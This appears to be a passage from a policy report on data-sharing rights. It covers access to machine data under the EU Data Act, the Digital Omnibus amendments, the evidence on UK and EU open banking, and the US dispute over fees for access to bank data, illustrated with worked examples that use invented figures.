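The recital doesn't mention AI models. Gauci classes platforms that host models in a large provider's cloud, such as Azure OpenAI Service and Amazon Bedrock, as data processing services. On that view, a start-up may send readings to a model there and use the answers. This would be hard to defend if the gatekeeper kept the readings to train its own models, since the start-up would in effect be handing it the data. It would also be hard to defend if a gatekeeper's assistant advised the factories directly, because that would look like subcontracting. A consumer chatbot probably isn't a data processing service on Gauci's view, so a start-up employee who pasted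 readings into Google's chatbot might breach the ban.

Gatekeepers can also obtain machine data through voluntary agreements with data holders, which recital 40 leaves unaffected. But a manufacturer may pass non-personal data to others only to fulfil its contract with the user, so a gatekeeper would need a manufacturer whose user contracts provide for such sharing. The exclusion therefore makes the data harder, but not impossible, for gatekeepers to get, and they still earn money when recipients rent computing power from them.

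### One start-up and ten thousand compressors

Each user must request the data separately, which may limit a small recipient more than any of the bans does. In a hypothetical example, 1,700 factories own the 10,000 connected compressors that a manufacturer has running in the EU. A maintenance start-up wants the data to train a model that predicts bearing failures, so it contacts every factory, at €200 each. One in five large owners agrees, as do one in ten medium-sized owners and one in forty small ones.

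| Owners | Machines each | Owners who agree | Machines reached | Sales cost per machine reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 large | 80 | 10 | 800 | €12.50 |
| 450 medium-sized | 8 | 45 | 360 | €250 |
| 1,200 small | 2 | 30 | 60 | €4,000 |
| All 1,700 | – | 85 | 1,220 | €279 |

The start-up reaches 12 per cent of the fleet. The manufacturer can learn from all 10,000 machines if it obtained permission in its sales contracts. If one compressor in 500 has a bearing failure each year, the manufacturer sees 20 failures and the start-up sees two or three.

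On the error curve described earlier, the start-up's removable error is about 1.2 times the manufacturer's if b is 0.082, and about 2.1 times if b is 0.35. The curve may understate the start-up's disadvantage here, because bearing failures are rare.

The start-up would probably focus on the large owners, because they account for two thirds of its machines but only €10,000 of the €340,000 it spends on sales. But a model trained only on data from large factories may work badly in a small workshop where the compressor runs for two hours a day.

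The manufacturer also keeps its own failure warnings, its diagnostic model and, very likely, its technicians' repair notes, which no sensor produced. Recital 25 gives it another defence, because business users may agree by contract to restrict further sharing and may accept proportionate compensation for waiving their right to share. If the manufacturer gave the ten large owners a discount for waiving that right, the start-up would be left with 420 machines, about 4 per cent of the fleet.

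Pooling could solve part of the problem. Recital 33 describes intermediaries that pool many users' data access so that others can use the data for machine learning, provided each user decides whether to take part and on what commercial terms. A trade association could ask its members for permission when they renew their membership, for much less than €200 per factory. A large model developer has a comparable advantage over a start-up if factories already use its assistant for office work, because it can ask for the data in a product they open every day, while the start-up has to call them first.

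### When a manufacturer may refuse

A manufacturer can withhold data only on a few narrow grounds, according to *Regulating data* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The safety ground applies when disclosure would undermine a security requirement for the product under EU or national law and could seriously harm people's health, safety or security. The contract with the user must also reflect the restriction. A compressor manufacturer might rely on this ground to withhold data that would help an intruder override a legally required pressure limit.

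Trade secrets are the other grounds for withholding data. A manufacturer might argue, for example, that second-by-second motor speeds reveal how its control software saves energy. The manufacturer must first identify the secret. It may then withhold the speeds if it and the recipient can't agree on protective measures, such as strict access controls, or suspend their transfer if the recipient later breaks the agreement.

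If the recipient accepts and follows the measures, the manufacturer can refuse only by showing that disclosure would still be highly likely to cause it serious economic damage, which recital 31 defines as serious and irreparable loss. The manufacturer must show this for each request and may not refuse a whole category of data on principle. Whichever ground it relies on, it must still send the data that the ground doesn't affect.

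The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) has been Germany's main authority for the Act since the country's implementing law took effect on 30 May 2026. The agency has published one notification form for safety refusals and another for trade secrets. A data holder must name the product and the withheld data, state whether the restriction affects a user or another recipient, give reasons, and confirm that it has told the affected party in writing. A refusal based on economic damage needs objective evidence of, for example, how confidential the data is, how novel the product is and whether trade secrets are enforceable in the countries concerned.

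A user or recipient who disagrees can complain to the competent authority, which must decide without undue delay whether sharing should start or resume. They can also go to court or, if the manufacturer agrees, to a dispute settlement body. A start-up with a few months' funding could go out of business even if it later gets a refusal overturned.

### The Digital Omnibus and foreign recipients

The European Commission proposed to widen these grounds on 19 November 2025 (Osborne Clarke, *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission*, 2025) as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a manufacturer could refuse to disclose trade secrets if it showed a high risk that non-EU entities subject to weaker or non-equivalent legal protection would unlawfully acquire, use or disclose them. The ground would also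 cover EU companies that such entities control. A manufacturer might use it against a maintenance company in Slovakia whose owner builds rival compressors abroad.

Member states disagreed about whether this went far enough. The Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (June 2026) described the original Act as a delicate balance between protecting trade secrets and providing enough good data for AI, research and innovation. Some governments wanted more freedom for data holders to refuse access, and an end to automatic notification of the authorities. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* named Germany, Portugal, Italy, Austria, Spain and France as supporters of stronger protection. In comments published by the Council, Czechia replied that the new wording would make the exemptions widely applicable and undermine the Act's main principles.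 It preferred an earlier draft, as did the Netherlands, Belgium, Malta and Greece.

The compromise text is closer to what supporters of stronger protection wanted. According to Greenberg Traurig, it drops the condition that refusals occur only in "exceptional circumstances" and lowers the required likelihood of economic damage from "highly likely" to "likely". It also turns the required evidence into a list of examples.

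The Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), explains the ground for refusing foreign recipients. Manufacturers would not need a full analysis of another country's law, and could point to poor enforcement, past infringements or foreign disclosure obligations that conflict with EU law. Foreign control could exist without a majority shareholding. But manufacturers should judge each case and not refuse every company from a given country.

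The Council of the EU announced its agreed position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Germany's objections included the lack of an impact assessment and the rules on cookies. Austria had already rejected the draft, according to the APA-OTS press release *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026). Austria wanted clear rules for requests involving trade secrets, rather than future Commission guidelines, and easier use of non-personal product data for AI.

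Some industry groups want the Data Act to exclude trade secrets altogether, so that manufacturers need not prove harm in each case. By contrast, the digital rights network EDRi (2026) argues that security and trade-secret concerns must not justify blanket refusals, and that manufacturers should have to offer secure access instead. It also wants a fast, independent review of refusals. With secure access, a start-up might run its model on the manufacturer's servers and take away the results without copying the motor speeds. Recital 8 already encourages bringing algorithms to the data.

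The European Parliament has not settled its position. In June its civil liberties and industry committees proposed additional oversight provisions for the Data Act and new rules on data intermediation in a joint draft report (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). Rudl wrote in October that Parliament was due to agree its position in February 2027, after which talks with the Council could begin. In December the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its negotiations because of divisions within its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party. The existing refusal rules remain in force until Parliament and the Council agree.

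The foreign-recipient ground could be used against some companies that the gatekeeper ban doesn't cover. A large American or Chinese model developer that isn't a gatekeeper would count as foreign-controlled even if it operated through a European subsidiary. The manufacturer would still have to show that the developer's home country protects trade secrets weakly, which may be difficult for the United States, where federal law protects them. A European start-up could also count as foreign-controlled if a foreign investor has decisive influence over it. A refusal could do the start-up more harm, because it may have no product without the manufacturer's motor speeds, while the large developer can probably do without them and can afford to contest the refusal.

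Other parts of the Omnibus would make data easier to use. The June draft would make registration voluntary for data intermediaries and let them offer other services without setting up a separate legal entity, because the Council concluded that current rules leave them without a sustainable business model. These changes could help firms that pool access for thousands of compressor owners. Rudl also reported that the Council would let companies train AI on personal data based on their "legitimate interest", while giving people a right to object. This change would matter for machines whose data reveals who was operating them.

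### The first fifteen months

The right to request data has applied since September 2025, but there is little public evidence of how people use it. No authority appears to have published how many requests users have made, how many manufacturers have refused or what recipients have built with the data. There is also no well-known court ruling on the sharing rules. It is not yet clear whether start-ups or large companies make most of the requests.

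Enforcement is also at an early stage. According to Simmons & Simmons, only Denmark, Finland, Germany, Lithuania, Malta and the Netherlands had fully implemented the Act in national law by September 2026. France had done so in part, and the other 20 member states had not finished. The rights apply in all 27 countries, but a country without implementing legislation has yet to finalise its competent authority and its penalties. Italy was among the 20, so an Italian compressor manufacturer that withholds a trade secret is supposed to notify an authority that Italy has yet to finalise.

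Even in Germany, regulators share responsibility for the Act. The Federal Network Agency enforces it, but the federal data protection commissioner supervises how businesses apply it to personal data. For other data protection matters, the same business answers to its own state's data protection authority. A start-up with a complaint about shift records may have to work out which regulator to call.

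Germany's notification forms could provide the first systematic evidence of refusals, because they record the product, the data, the reason and the type of party affected. They won't show how many requests succeeded, or how many users never asked because they had signed away the right or didn't know about it. The European Union has set its formal review of the Act for 12 September 2028, when the first products under the design duty will have been on the market for two years.

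## Open banking in the United Kingdom and the European Union

Bank customers in the United Kingdom and the European Union have had a right to share their data since 2018, seven years before machine owners gained a similar right. Open banking lets customers tell their bank to send their account records to another company. Economists have had time to study which companies entered the market as a result.

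### From consent to transaction record

Suppose a Barclays customer wants a budgeting app to sort their spending. The app lists the records it needs and sends the customer to Barclays' login page. The customer logs in, usually with a fingerprint or a code, and picks the accounts to share. Barclays then gives the app a digital token that allows access only to those accounts.

From then on, the app can call the bank's application programming interface (API), a set of rules that lets two programs exchange information. The app presents the token and a certificate showing that it is licensed, and the bank returns the records. The app never learns the customer's password, whereas earlier budgeting apps often asked for it and logged in as the customer, a practice known as screen scraping.

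Open Banking Limited, which maintains the UK's standards, lists separate addresses for balances, transactions, direct debits, standing orders and saved payees in its *API Performance Stats*. Each transaction contains little more than a date, an amount and a description, but a year of them can show regular salary deposits, overdrafts and late payments. These help to predict whether someone will repay a loan, according to *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina, Bahaj and colleagues, 2024). Bank records contain some of the labels that compressor readings lack, because a missed bill is itself an outcome. The bank does not share its own risk rating of the customer.

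### The UK order and the EU directive

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in 2016 that the older and larger banks did not have to compete hard enough for customers. Its Retail Banking Market Investigation Order 2017 required the nine largest current account providers to build common interfaces and pay for the body that runs the standards. The nine are AIB, Bank of Ireland, Barclays, Danske Bank, HSBC, Lloyds, Nationwide, NatWest and Santander. The service opened on 13 January 2018, according to TechRepublic's *UK Open Banking Celebrates 8th Anniversary With 16M Users* (2026).

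The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) took effect on the same day. It covers every bank or other provider that offers payment accounts accessible online, but unlike the UK order, it did not create a single technical standard. The UK wrote the directive into its own law before leaving the EU and kept the rules afterwards.

Under PSD2, only authorised or registered firms may receive customers' account data. A company that only reads accounts faces lighter rules than one that also starts payments. It must register and carry professional indemnity insurance, but needs no minimum capital. The bank may not require a contract with the recipient, so the recipient generally pays nothing for the data. In the EU, the customer must normally prove their identity to the bank again every 180 days, or the recipient loses access.

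The directive also limits a firm that reads accounts to using and storing the data for the service the customer explicitly requested. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities allows other uses only if the customer consents or a law requires them. A budgeting app therefore needs its customers' agreement before it trains an unrelated AI model on their spending. PSD2 has no equivalent of the Data Act's ban on gatekeepers, and any company that obtains the licence may ask customers for access.

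In June 2026 UK open banking had 18.81 million user connections, according to Open Banking Limited. That was 4.2 per cent fewer than in May, but more than the 16.5 million that Joachim reported for December in *Open banking in 2025*. Open Banking Limited cannot tell when the same person uses the service through two bank brands, so it counts that person twice. Its claim that 15.1 million users in 2025 amounted to nearly one in three adults therefore looks too high. Its *Open Banking Impact Report* put the share of consumers and businesses using the service at one in five in March 2025, up from one in 17 four years earlier.

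Apps made 2.81 billion API calls in June 2026 and more than 3.1 billion in October. The June figure was about 150 calls per connection, or five a day, so most calls probably come from software refreshing balances rather than customers checking them. Account information, such as balances and transaction histories, made up about 80 per cent of the traffic in 2025, according to Open Banking Limited's *2 Billion API calls and 15 Million users* (2025).

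### Evidence that newcomers entered

The UK had 145 authorised third-party providers early in 2026, according to Open Banking Limited's *New analysis reveals £43bn annual open banking opportunity for the UK economy* (2026). Some of these firms might have started without open banking, so the count doesn't establish that open banking brought them into the market.

Babina and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of open banking policy. They recorded what governments had done in the world's 168 largest countries, which produce more than 99 per cent of global output. By October 2021, regulators in 80 of them had taken some steps and 49 had adopted their main policies. The researchers used venture capital investment in fintechs, start-ups that offer financial services through software, to measure entry.

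Because countries adopted their policies at different times, Babina, Buchak and Gornall could use a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in investment after a country adopts its policy with the change over the same period in countries that have not adopted one. If investment grew by 80 per cent in adopting countries and by 20 per cent elsewhere, for example, the estimated effect would be 50 per cent, because 1.8 is one and a half times 1.2. Their April 2022 draft also estimated a 50 per cent increase from the real data, with larger effects where policies were more comprehensive. The April 2024 version reports a surge in investment that began after adoption, and finds that adopting countries had not diverged from the others beforehand.

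Countries that adopted a policy had not diverged from the others beforehand, which makes it less likely that governments simply acted where fintech was already booming. This doesn't rule out the effect of other changes made at the same time, such as easier licensing for start-ups. Countries whose residents were more willing to share data with fintechs were more likely to adopt a policy and also saw larger increases in investment afterwards, so the estimate may not apply to countries where people are warier.

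Venture capital also reflects what investors expected, and a funded start-up may fail. The UK evidence comes closer to measuring actual business activity. Babina and colleagues compared firms eligible for a data-sharing policy, which applied only to those with annual sales below £25 million, with firms that were not. Eligible firms formed more new relationships with non-bank lenders, and those that did paid less interest. The gains went disproportionately to firms that had borrowed before, which were more likely to get new loans.

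The £25 million limit comes from the UK's Commercial Credit Data Sharing scheme, under which large banks pass small firms' records to credit reference agencies, which supply them to lenders. The result therefore supports the general claim that bank records help newcomers to lend, but it doesn't test the interfaces that the CMA ordered.

The evidence for consumers is weaker. A survey by the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, found two largely separate groups of users: people who share data to manage their money and people who share it to borrow. The first group had greater financial knowledge and the second had greater access to credit, but people who seek out these services may already have differed from others.

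### What bank records add to a lending model

A new lender without bank records has to judge borrowers on information available to every lender. Babina and colleagues found that in the US mortgage market, non-bank and fintech lenders overwhelmingly relied on standard credit scores, while banks were much more likely to use their own models, which produced more individualized interest rates.

*Open banking and customer data sharing* (Nam, 2022) studies applications to a large German fintech lender, where borrowers could choose to share their bank data. Applicants who shared it were more likely to get a loan and paid lower interest. Approval rates improved most for those with poor credit scores, and interest rates improved most for those with good scores. The standard variables in a credit score explained much less of the lender's decisions when applicants shared data, which suggests that the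 lender was using the new information.

Better terms for people who share their data don't necessarily mean that the lender predicts better, since it might simply reward people for sharing. Ghosh and colleagues, in a 2022 study that Babina and colleagues cite, found that transaction data directly improved the screening of commercial loans. Research on another kind of data suggests how large such gains could be. In 2020 Berg and colleagues studied purchases on credit at a German online shop and tried to predict which customers would not pay. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random customer who pays above a random customer who doesn't, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

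A credit bureau's score alone reached 68.3 per cent. A few traces that customers left on the website, such as device type and email provider, reached 69.6 per cent, and the two together reached 73.6 per cent. These traces are not bank records, and a year of income and spending data may well add more. But the study shows that a lender can improve on the bureau's score with data that cost almost nothing and without a particularly large model.

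### When access overshoots

Better predictions by a newcomer do not always help borrowers. *Open banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2023) models a bank and a fintech competing to lend. The bank has its customers' records, while the fintech has less data but may have better methods of analysing it. If open banking makes their predictions equally good, competition intensifies and borrowers gain. If the fintech has better methods and also gets the records, its lead over the bank can become larger than the bank's original lead.

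A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. One hundred people each ask both a bank and a fintech for a £1,000 loan. Ninety will repay in full and ten will repay nothing. Each lender tests the applicants and makes offers only to those who pass, at up to 30 per cent interest. Both tests pass everyone who will repay and catch some of those who won't, 60 per cent in the bank's case. The lenders pay nothing for the money they lend, and applicants accept the cheaper offer. A rival could undercut a lender that always offered the same rate, so rates vary and the table gives averages.

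| Unreliable applicants the fintech catches | Expected profit of the lender with the better test | Rate reliable borrowers pay | Unreliable applicants who get a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | £3,000 (bank) | 11.6% | 75% |
| 55% | £500 (bank) | 7.7% | 64% |
| 60% | none | about 7% | about 60% |
| 90% | £3,000 (fintech) | 7.9% | 41% |

The lender with the weaker test earns nothing on average. Its rival has already turned down some of the applicants who accept its offers, so the weaker lender has to bid cautiously and sometimes not bid at all. The better-informed lender can then charge more. Its profit equals the number of unreliable applicants, times the size of the loan, times the gap between the two tests. In the top and bottom rows, that is 10 × £1,000 × 0.3, or £3,000.

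Whether borrowers gain depends on how well the fintech could already detect unreliable applicants. If access to bank records raises its detection rate from 30 to 90 per cent, reliable borrowers pay 7.9 per cent interest instead of 11.6. If the rate was already 55 per cent, the same access raises their interest from 7.7 to 7.9 per cent. In that case, lenders lose £2,300 less on bad loans, but the better-informed lender's profit grows by £2,500, and reliable borrowers pay the difference. Unreliable applicants also get fewer loans, so both groups are worse off.

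Zhiguo He and colleagues found that letting borrowers decide whether to share their records doesn't always protect them, because lenders draw conclusions from the decision itself. Suppose that 70 of 90 reliable applicants share their records and 8 of 10 unreliable ones refuse. The group that refuses then has 20 reliable and 8 unreliable applicants. A lender that knows nothing else about them has to charge 40 per cent interest to break even, compared with 11 per cent if it treated all 100 applicants alike, so reliable people who refuse because they want to keep their spending private pay more.

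Refusal is a weaker sign of unreliability when many people refuse for privacy reasons. If 60 reliable applicants and 9 unreliable ones withhold their records, the break-even rate for that group is only 15 per cent. Babina and colleagues built this effect into a model. With values taken from UK data, open banking left all customers better off, including those who refused, because the benefits of more competition outweighed the suspicion that refusing raised. When firms use the data for advice rather than screening, no one loses in the model, because a budgeting app has no reason to turn anyone away.

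In Nam's German data, riskier applicants shared their records more readily than safer ones. Someone with a poor credit score has little to lose by sharing, and a healthy bank account may be the best evidence they can offer. Babina and colleagues also report from Nam's work that the vast majority of the lender's applicants who shared a credit report would not share bank data as well. When refusal is that common, a lender can't infer much from it. Refusal may become more informative if sharing becomes normal and only a few people hold out.

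### New payment rules and a proposal on the way out

PSD2's data access rights cover only payment accounts. In June 2023, the Commission proposed replacing PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation and an accompanying directive. It also proposed a regulation on Financial Data Access (FiDA) that would extend customers' rights to savings, investments, loans, pensions and many kinds of insurance.

The Council and Parliament reached a provisional deal on the payment rules in November 2025. The replacement rules do not yet apply, so PSD2 still governs access in December 2026. The Commission's draft kept the basic right of access and aimed to make it work better. Banks would have to give customers a dashboard for viewing and withdrawing permissions, and could not put listed obstacles in a recipient's way. The draft did not bar gatekeepers from access.

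On 4 November 2026 the Commission announced in its 2027 work programme that it would withdraw the FiDA proposal within six months. According to Domain Brief's *Die EU-Kommission will den Entwurf zum Zugang zu Finanzdaten zurückziehen* (2026), the Commission's reasons were that the draft had been before Parliament and the Council for more than three years, the institutions had held no joint negotiations since June 2025, and no majority was expected in the Council. The proposal formally remains pending until it is withdrawn, but banks and insurers have little reason to prepare for it.

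Unlike PSD2, the draft would have let data holders charge reasonable compensation for access. Holders and recipients would have joined common schemes that set technical standards. The draft also instructed the EU's banking and insurance supervisors to write guidelines on how firms may use the data in credit scoring and in pricing life and health insurance. Consumer groups had pressed for firm limits of this kind, because an insurer or lender that sees more of a customer's finances can also raise the price or refuse the customer. The model by He and colleagues predicts a similar effect for credit.

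Whether to give gatekeepers access was among the hardest questions. The Commission's 2023 draft did not exclude them, but it barred a company that obtained the data from sharing it with the rest of its corporate group. Governments, notably Germany's, later pressed to exclude gatekeepers outright. The withdrawal leaves the question unresolved.

Banks and insurers welcomed the withdrawal. In IT Finanzmagazin's *EU will bei FIDA den Stecker ziehen* (2026), Jörg Asmussen, who heads the German insurers' association, dismissed the plan as expensive infrastructure that no customer had asked for. Tanja Müller-Ziegler, a board member of the association of German cooperative banks, argued that it would have let large technology companies from outside Europe into European financial data. Her association prefers interfaces that banks offer under contract and that create no right of access, such as the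 German banking industry's giroAPI.

Demand is hard to judge in advance. UK open banking took eight years to reach 18.8 million connections, even though it covers accounts people use every day, and few people check their pension that often. The Commission's impact assessment put the annual economic benefit of opening up financial data at €4.6 billion to €12.4 billion, but that forecast depends on how many customers take part, and the insurers doubt that many will.

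Fintechs dispute who gains from withdrawal, and so does Nolan (2026) in *AI's Back Door to Finance*, a commentary for the think tank CEPA. Nolan compares a small European company's AI assistant with one from a global platform that has hundreds of millions of users. Without a legal right of access, the platform can still make commercial deals with banks and insurers, while the small company may struggle to get the data at all. Nolan accepts that the financial industry had legitimate concerns about costs, confidentiality and security.

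Müller-Ziegler and Nolan both expect the technology giants to profit, but in opposite ways. Excluding gatekeepers would have answered much of Müller-Ziegler's objection while keeping the right that small firms need. But, as under the Data Act, the exclusion would not have covered large model developers that are not gatekeepers. Nolan's argument is stronger for pensions and insurance, where newcomers have no legal right to access the data, than for payment accounts, where PSD2 still gives them one.

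### The capabilities that spread

Budgeting apps are the clearest example of newcomers gaining from open banking. A budgeting app is nearly useless without its customer's transactions, and open banking delivers them free from every bank the customer uses. A single bank has data on only its own accounts, so the newcomer can have a fuller picture than any of the banks. Sorting supermarket payments from rent doesn't take a very capable model, so a small firm can do it well. ESCP Business School's *Unlocking the Power of Bank Deposit Data* reports that the investment that followed open banking went to budgeting apps, payment platforms, lending, and software for regulatory compliance.

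Credit scoring has spread as well, though less evenly. A newcomer can see an applicant's income and spending, but to train a model it also needs to know which earlier borrowers defaulted. Banks have decades of loan records, while a start-up has to make its own loans and wait to see who defaults, or buy records from a credit agency. Open banking also gives it only the accounts of applicants who agreed to share them, and they may differ from the people it would like to lend to next. Large lenders can use shared account data too, since banks may receive it on the same terms as fintechs.

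Larger firms may still have a big advantage once everyone has the data. In separate work from 2024, Babina and other co-authors found that larger firms benefit more from investing in AI, and that AI use is associated with rising industrial concentration. However, they studied a setting in which firms mostly controlled their customers' data, which open banking changes.

There is little sign that fraud detection has spread. Open Banking Limited reports that fraud affected 0.013 per cent of open banking transactions between March 2024 and September 2025, compared with an average of 0.045 per cent for bank transfers. The difference may be due more to customers logging in at their own bank, and to the kinds of payment involved, than to better AI. A firm needs confirmed cases of fraud to train a fraud detector, and PSD2 gives it no right to a bank's investigation files.

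None of these uses requires a general-purpose model, and bank records have probably added little to the training of one. Repayment outcomes could make useful training tasks, but the directive's purpose limit prevents that use unless customers agree to it.

General-purpose AI instead uses account data for grounding, which means consulting a customer's records to answer questions about their money. In November 2026 the AI search company Perplexity, working with the data aggregator Plaid, began offering financial analysis of this kind in 17 European countries. According to Nolan, Europe's open banking rules made the launch possible. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini already connect to accounts in the United States, where the legal right to the data is much less secure.

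## Open banking in the United States: who pays for access

By 2024 at least 100 million Americans had let another company see their financial records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025). That is about three in ten people, at least as high a share as in the UK. American banks offered these connections before any rule required them to, partly because customers wanted budgeting and payment apps and partly because the banks expected a rule. The rule came in October 2024, but no bank has yet had to follow it. Banks, app companies and the regulator are still arguing about who should pay for the data.

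### Section 1033 and the 2024 rule

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, requires banks to give customers electronic records of their own accounts on request, under rules that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes. Banks may withhold confidential commercial information, such as the algorithm behind a credit score. The section doesn't mention a price or define which companies may ask on a customer's behalf.

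The CFPB took 14 years to finish its rule. Banks and similar institutions with at least $850 million in assets, along with certain non-banks, would have had to supply 24 months of transactions, the account's terms, basic account information and the details an app needs to start a payment. The rule would initially have applied to credit cards and ordinary bank accounts. The largest institutions had until 1 April 2026 to comply, and the smallest covered institutions had until April 2030.

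Under the rule, banks could not charge customers or recipients for the data. A recipient could use it only as "reasonably necessary" for the product or service the customer had requested, and needed new permission after a year. An American budgeting app would therefore have been in much the same position as a British one. FDATA, a trade group for financial data companies, called the rule imperfect but a critical foundation for consumers' rights.

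### The regulator changes its mind

Forcht Bank, the Kentucky Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, sued the CFPB on the day it finalised the rule. They argued that the agency had exceeded the powers Congress gave it. The CFPB came under new leadership after the change of president, and in May 2025 its chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, asked the court to throw out its own rule as unlawful. That left the Financial Technology Association, an industry group that had just won permission to join the case, to defend the rule.

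Two months later, on 29 July, the CFPB reversed itself again and told the court it would rewrite the rule quickly, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Presses to Rewrite Open Banking Rule*. In August it published 36 questions about fees, data security, privacy and who may act for a consumer. American Banker's *CFPB revamps 1033 open banking rule with new focus on fees* described this as an about-face.

The litigation had already delayed the first deadline by 90 days, to 30 June 2026, when the Kentucky court barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule. The court found that the banks would probably succeed in showing that the rule exceeded the agency's authority and was arbitrary, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*. The appeal is on hold while the CFPB works on a replacement, so both deadlines passed without effect.

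The CFPB's expedited rewrite of the rule was also slow to appear. In November 2025, people familiar with the plan expected it within three weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Likely to Take Quicker Route in Revising Open Banking Rule*. The agency was running out of money at the time, and the Justice Department had concluded that the CFPB could not draw new funds from the Federal Reserve until the central bank was profitable.

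The CFPB sent a proposal for White House review in August 2026. Such reviews should normally take no more than 90 days and often finish much sooner, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog from the law firm Ballard Spahr. The 90 days ended in November, but the CFPB does not appear to have published the proposal by early December. Ballard Spahr reported in June that the agency was considering letting banks charge for access after a certain number of free requests. The firm expects most of the other duties to survive in some form.

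Publication is unlikely to settle the matter, because experts expect either the banks or the fintechs to sue, depending on the fees (Berry, 2026, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*).

### JPMorgan's bill

In the summer of 2025, without waiting for a new rule, JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, told data aggregators that they would have to pay for access. An aggregator collects customers' records from many banks and passes them to apps, so a budgeting app needs one connection instead of thousands. Forbes reported in July that the new prices would cost Plaid, a leading aggregator, about $300 million a year, more than three quarters of its 2024 revenue.

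The bank objected to the volume of requests. According to a JPMorgan memo that CNBC obtained that month, aggregators made 1.89 billion requests in June 2025, and only 13 per cent of them came from something a customer had just done. Software made the rest in the background, using permission the customer had given when first connecting the account. If Plaid had made all of these requests, $300 million a year would come to about 1.3 cents each at June's volume. Plaid made only some of them, so the average price would have been higher.

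JPMorgan and Plaid announced a contract in September 2025 that "includes a pricing structure", but they did not publish the prices. They said the deal would not affect what Plaid charges its existing customers.

Banks argue that secure interfaces cost money to build and run, that companies in other industries routinely charge for this kind of access, and that section 1033 does not forbid them from recovering their costs. The argument is strongest for small banks, which have to spread the cost of an interface over fewer customers. Fintech trade groups and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reply that the statute gives consumers a right to their data and already prohibits such charges. They also warn that fees would restrict data flow and reduce competition.

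JPMorgan's reported prices make cost recovery a less convincing explanation. The highest were for companies that focus on payments, even though sending an account balance costs the bank the same whoever receives it. Payments made directly from a bank account compete with card payments, on which banks earn fees, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that JPMorgan may have wanted to discourage direct payments. Banks can answer that payments expose them to more fraud. The 2024 rule left existing liability rules in place, so a bank could still have to refund a customer after a fraud that began with an app.

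European rules either require free access, as PSD2 does, or tie the price to cost, as the Data Act and the order on Google search data do. Because the American open banking rule is blocked, a bank in the United States can charge whatever a recipient will pay.

### Who can afford a request

If every bank charged one cent per request, a little less than the lowest estimate from JPMorgan's reported bill, an American with two connected accounts could generate $36 in charges a year. That assumes the app refreshed each account about 150 times a month, as UK apps do, for a total of 3,600 requests a year. If the app fetched data only when the customer opened it, about 40 requests a month across both accounts might be enough, and the charges would fall to $4.80 a year. The revenue figures below are invented.

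| Company | Yearly revenue per user | Charges with constant refreshing | Charges when the customer opens the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small budgeting app, funded by adverts and referrals | $20 | 180% of revenue | 24% of revenue |
| Data aggregator, paid by the app | $8 | 450% | 60% |
| AI assistant on a $20 monthly subscription | $240 | 15% | 2% |

The aggregator can't absorb the charges in either case, so it would have to pass them on. The small app could survive by refreshing its data less often, but it would lose features such as a warning that tomorrow's rent will overdraw the account. The AI company could easily cover the cost of keeping those features, because customers already pay it for many other things.

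The table overstates the charges if only a few banks demand fees or if large buyers get discounts. Such discounts would further favour big companies, because a bank might want a good relationship with an assistant that hundreds of millions of people use, while an app with 50,000 users has little to offer JPMorgan in a negotiation.

A free allowance could protect the small app, depending on how the CFPB designs it. With 100 free requests per user each month, any app that fetches data only when opened would pay nothing, including the AI company's. The constantly refreshing app would still owe $24 a year per user, more than it earns. A per-company allowance would help small firms more. If a bank gave every company 10 million free requests a month, an app with 50,000 users at that bank would make 2 million requests on the lower setting and pay nothing. An assistant with 5 million users there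 would make 200 million and pay for 95 per cent of them.

Small apps mostly reach banks through aggregators. If a bank counted all of an aggregator's requests as coming from one company, the apps behind it would use up the free allowance within hours and split the fees for any further requests. The rule would need to count requests separately for each app that receives the data.

### One connection to many banks

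Without an enforceable rule, banks and data recipients have to negotiate their own terms. Their contracts cover liability, security, service levels and audit rights as well as fees, according to PYMNTS. A start-up can't negotiate thousands of contracts, so it depends on an aggregator that already has them. The high fixed cost of negotiating these contracts tends to leave a market with only a few aggregators.

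No official body appears to publish aggregators' shares of connections, but Plaid is large. It had links to about 11,000 financial institutions and 200 million bank accounts, according to the complaint the US Justice Department filed in 2020 to stop the card company Visa from buying it. Visa dropped the purchase in early 2021. Established financial companies own some of Plaid's rivals. Mastercard owns Finicity, and Fidelity and a group of large banks own Akoya.

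Aggregators also learn from the data that passes through them. Glenbrook's *Everything We Announced at Plaid Effects 2026* reports that Plaid announced a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, for understanding transactions across its network. Plaid reported a 13 per cent improvement in sorting transactions into categories and a 48 per cent improvement in classifying income. The announcement did not include the starting accuracy, so the size of the gains is hard to judge. A 13 per cent improvement would raise accuracy from 80 per cent to about 90 per cent, but from 50 per cent to only about 57 per cent.

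Pooling helps because bank records are full of obscure descriptions. A budgeting app that sees "BLUEDOOR 4471" once may be unable to identify the merchant. An aggregator may see it on 5,000 accounts, mostly for about four dollars and before nine in the morning, and can infer that the merchant is a café. A bank can do the same only with its own customers' spending. The aggregator holds the kind of pooled data that a maintenance start-up would struggle to assemble under the EU Data Act.

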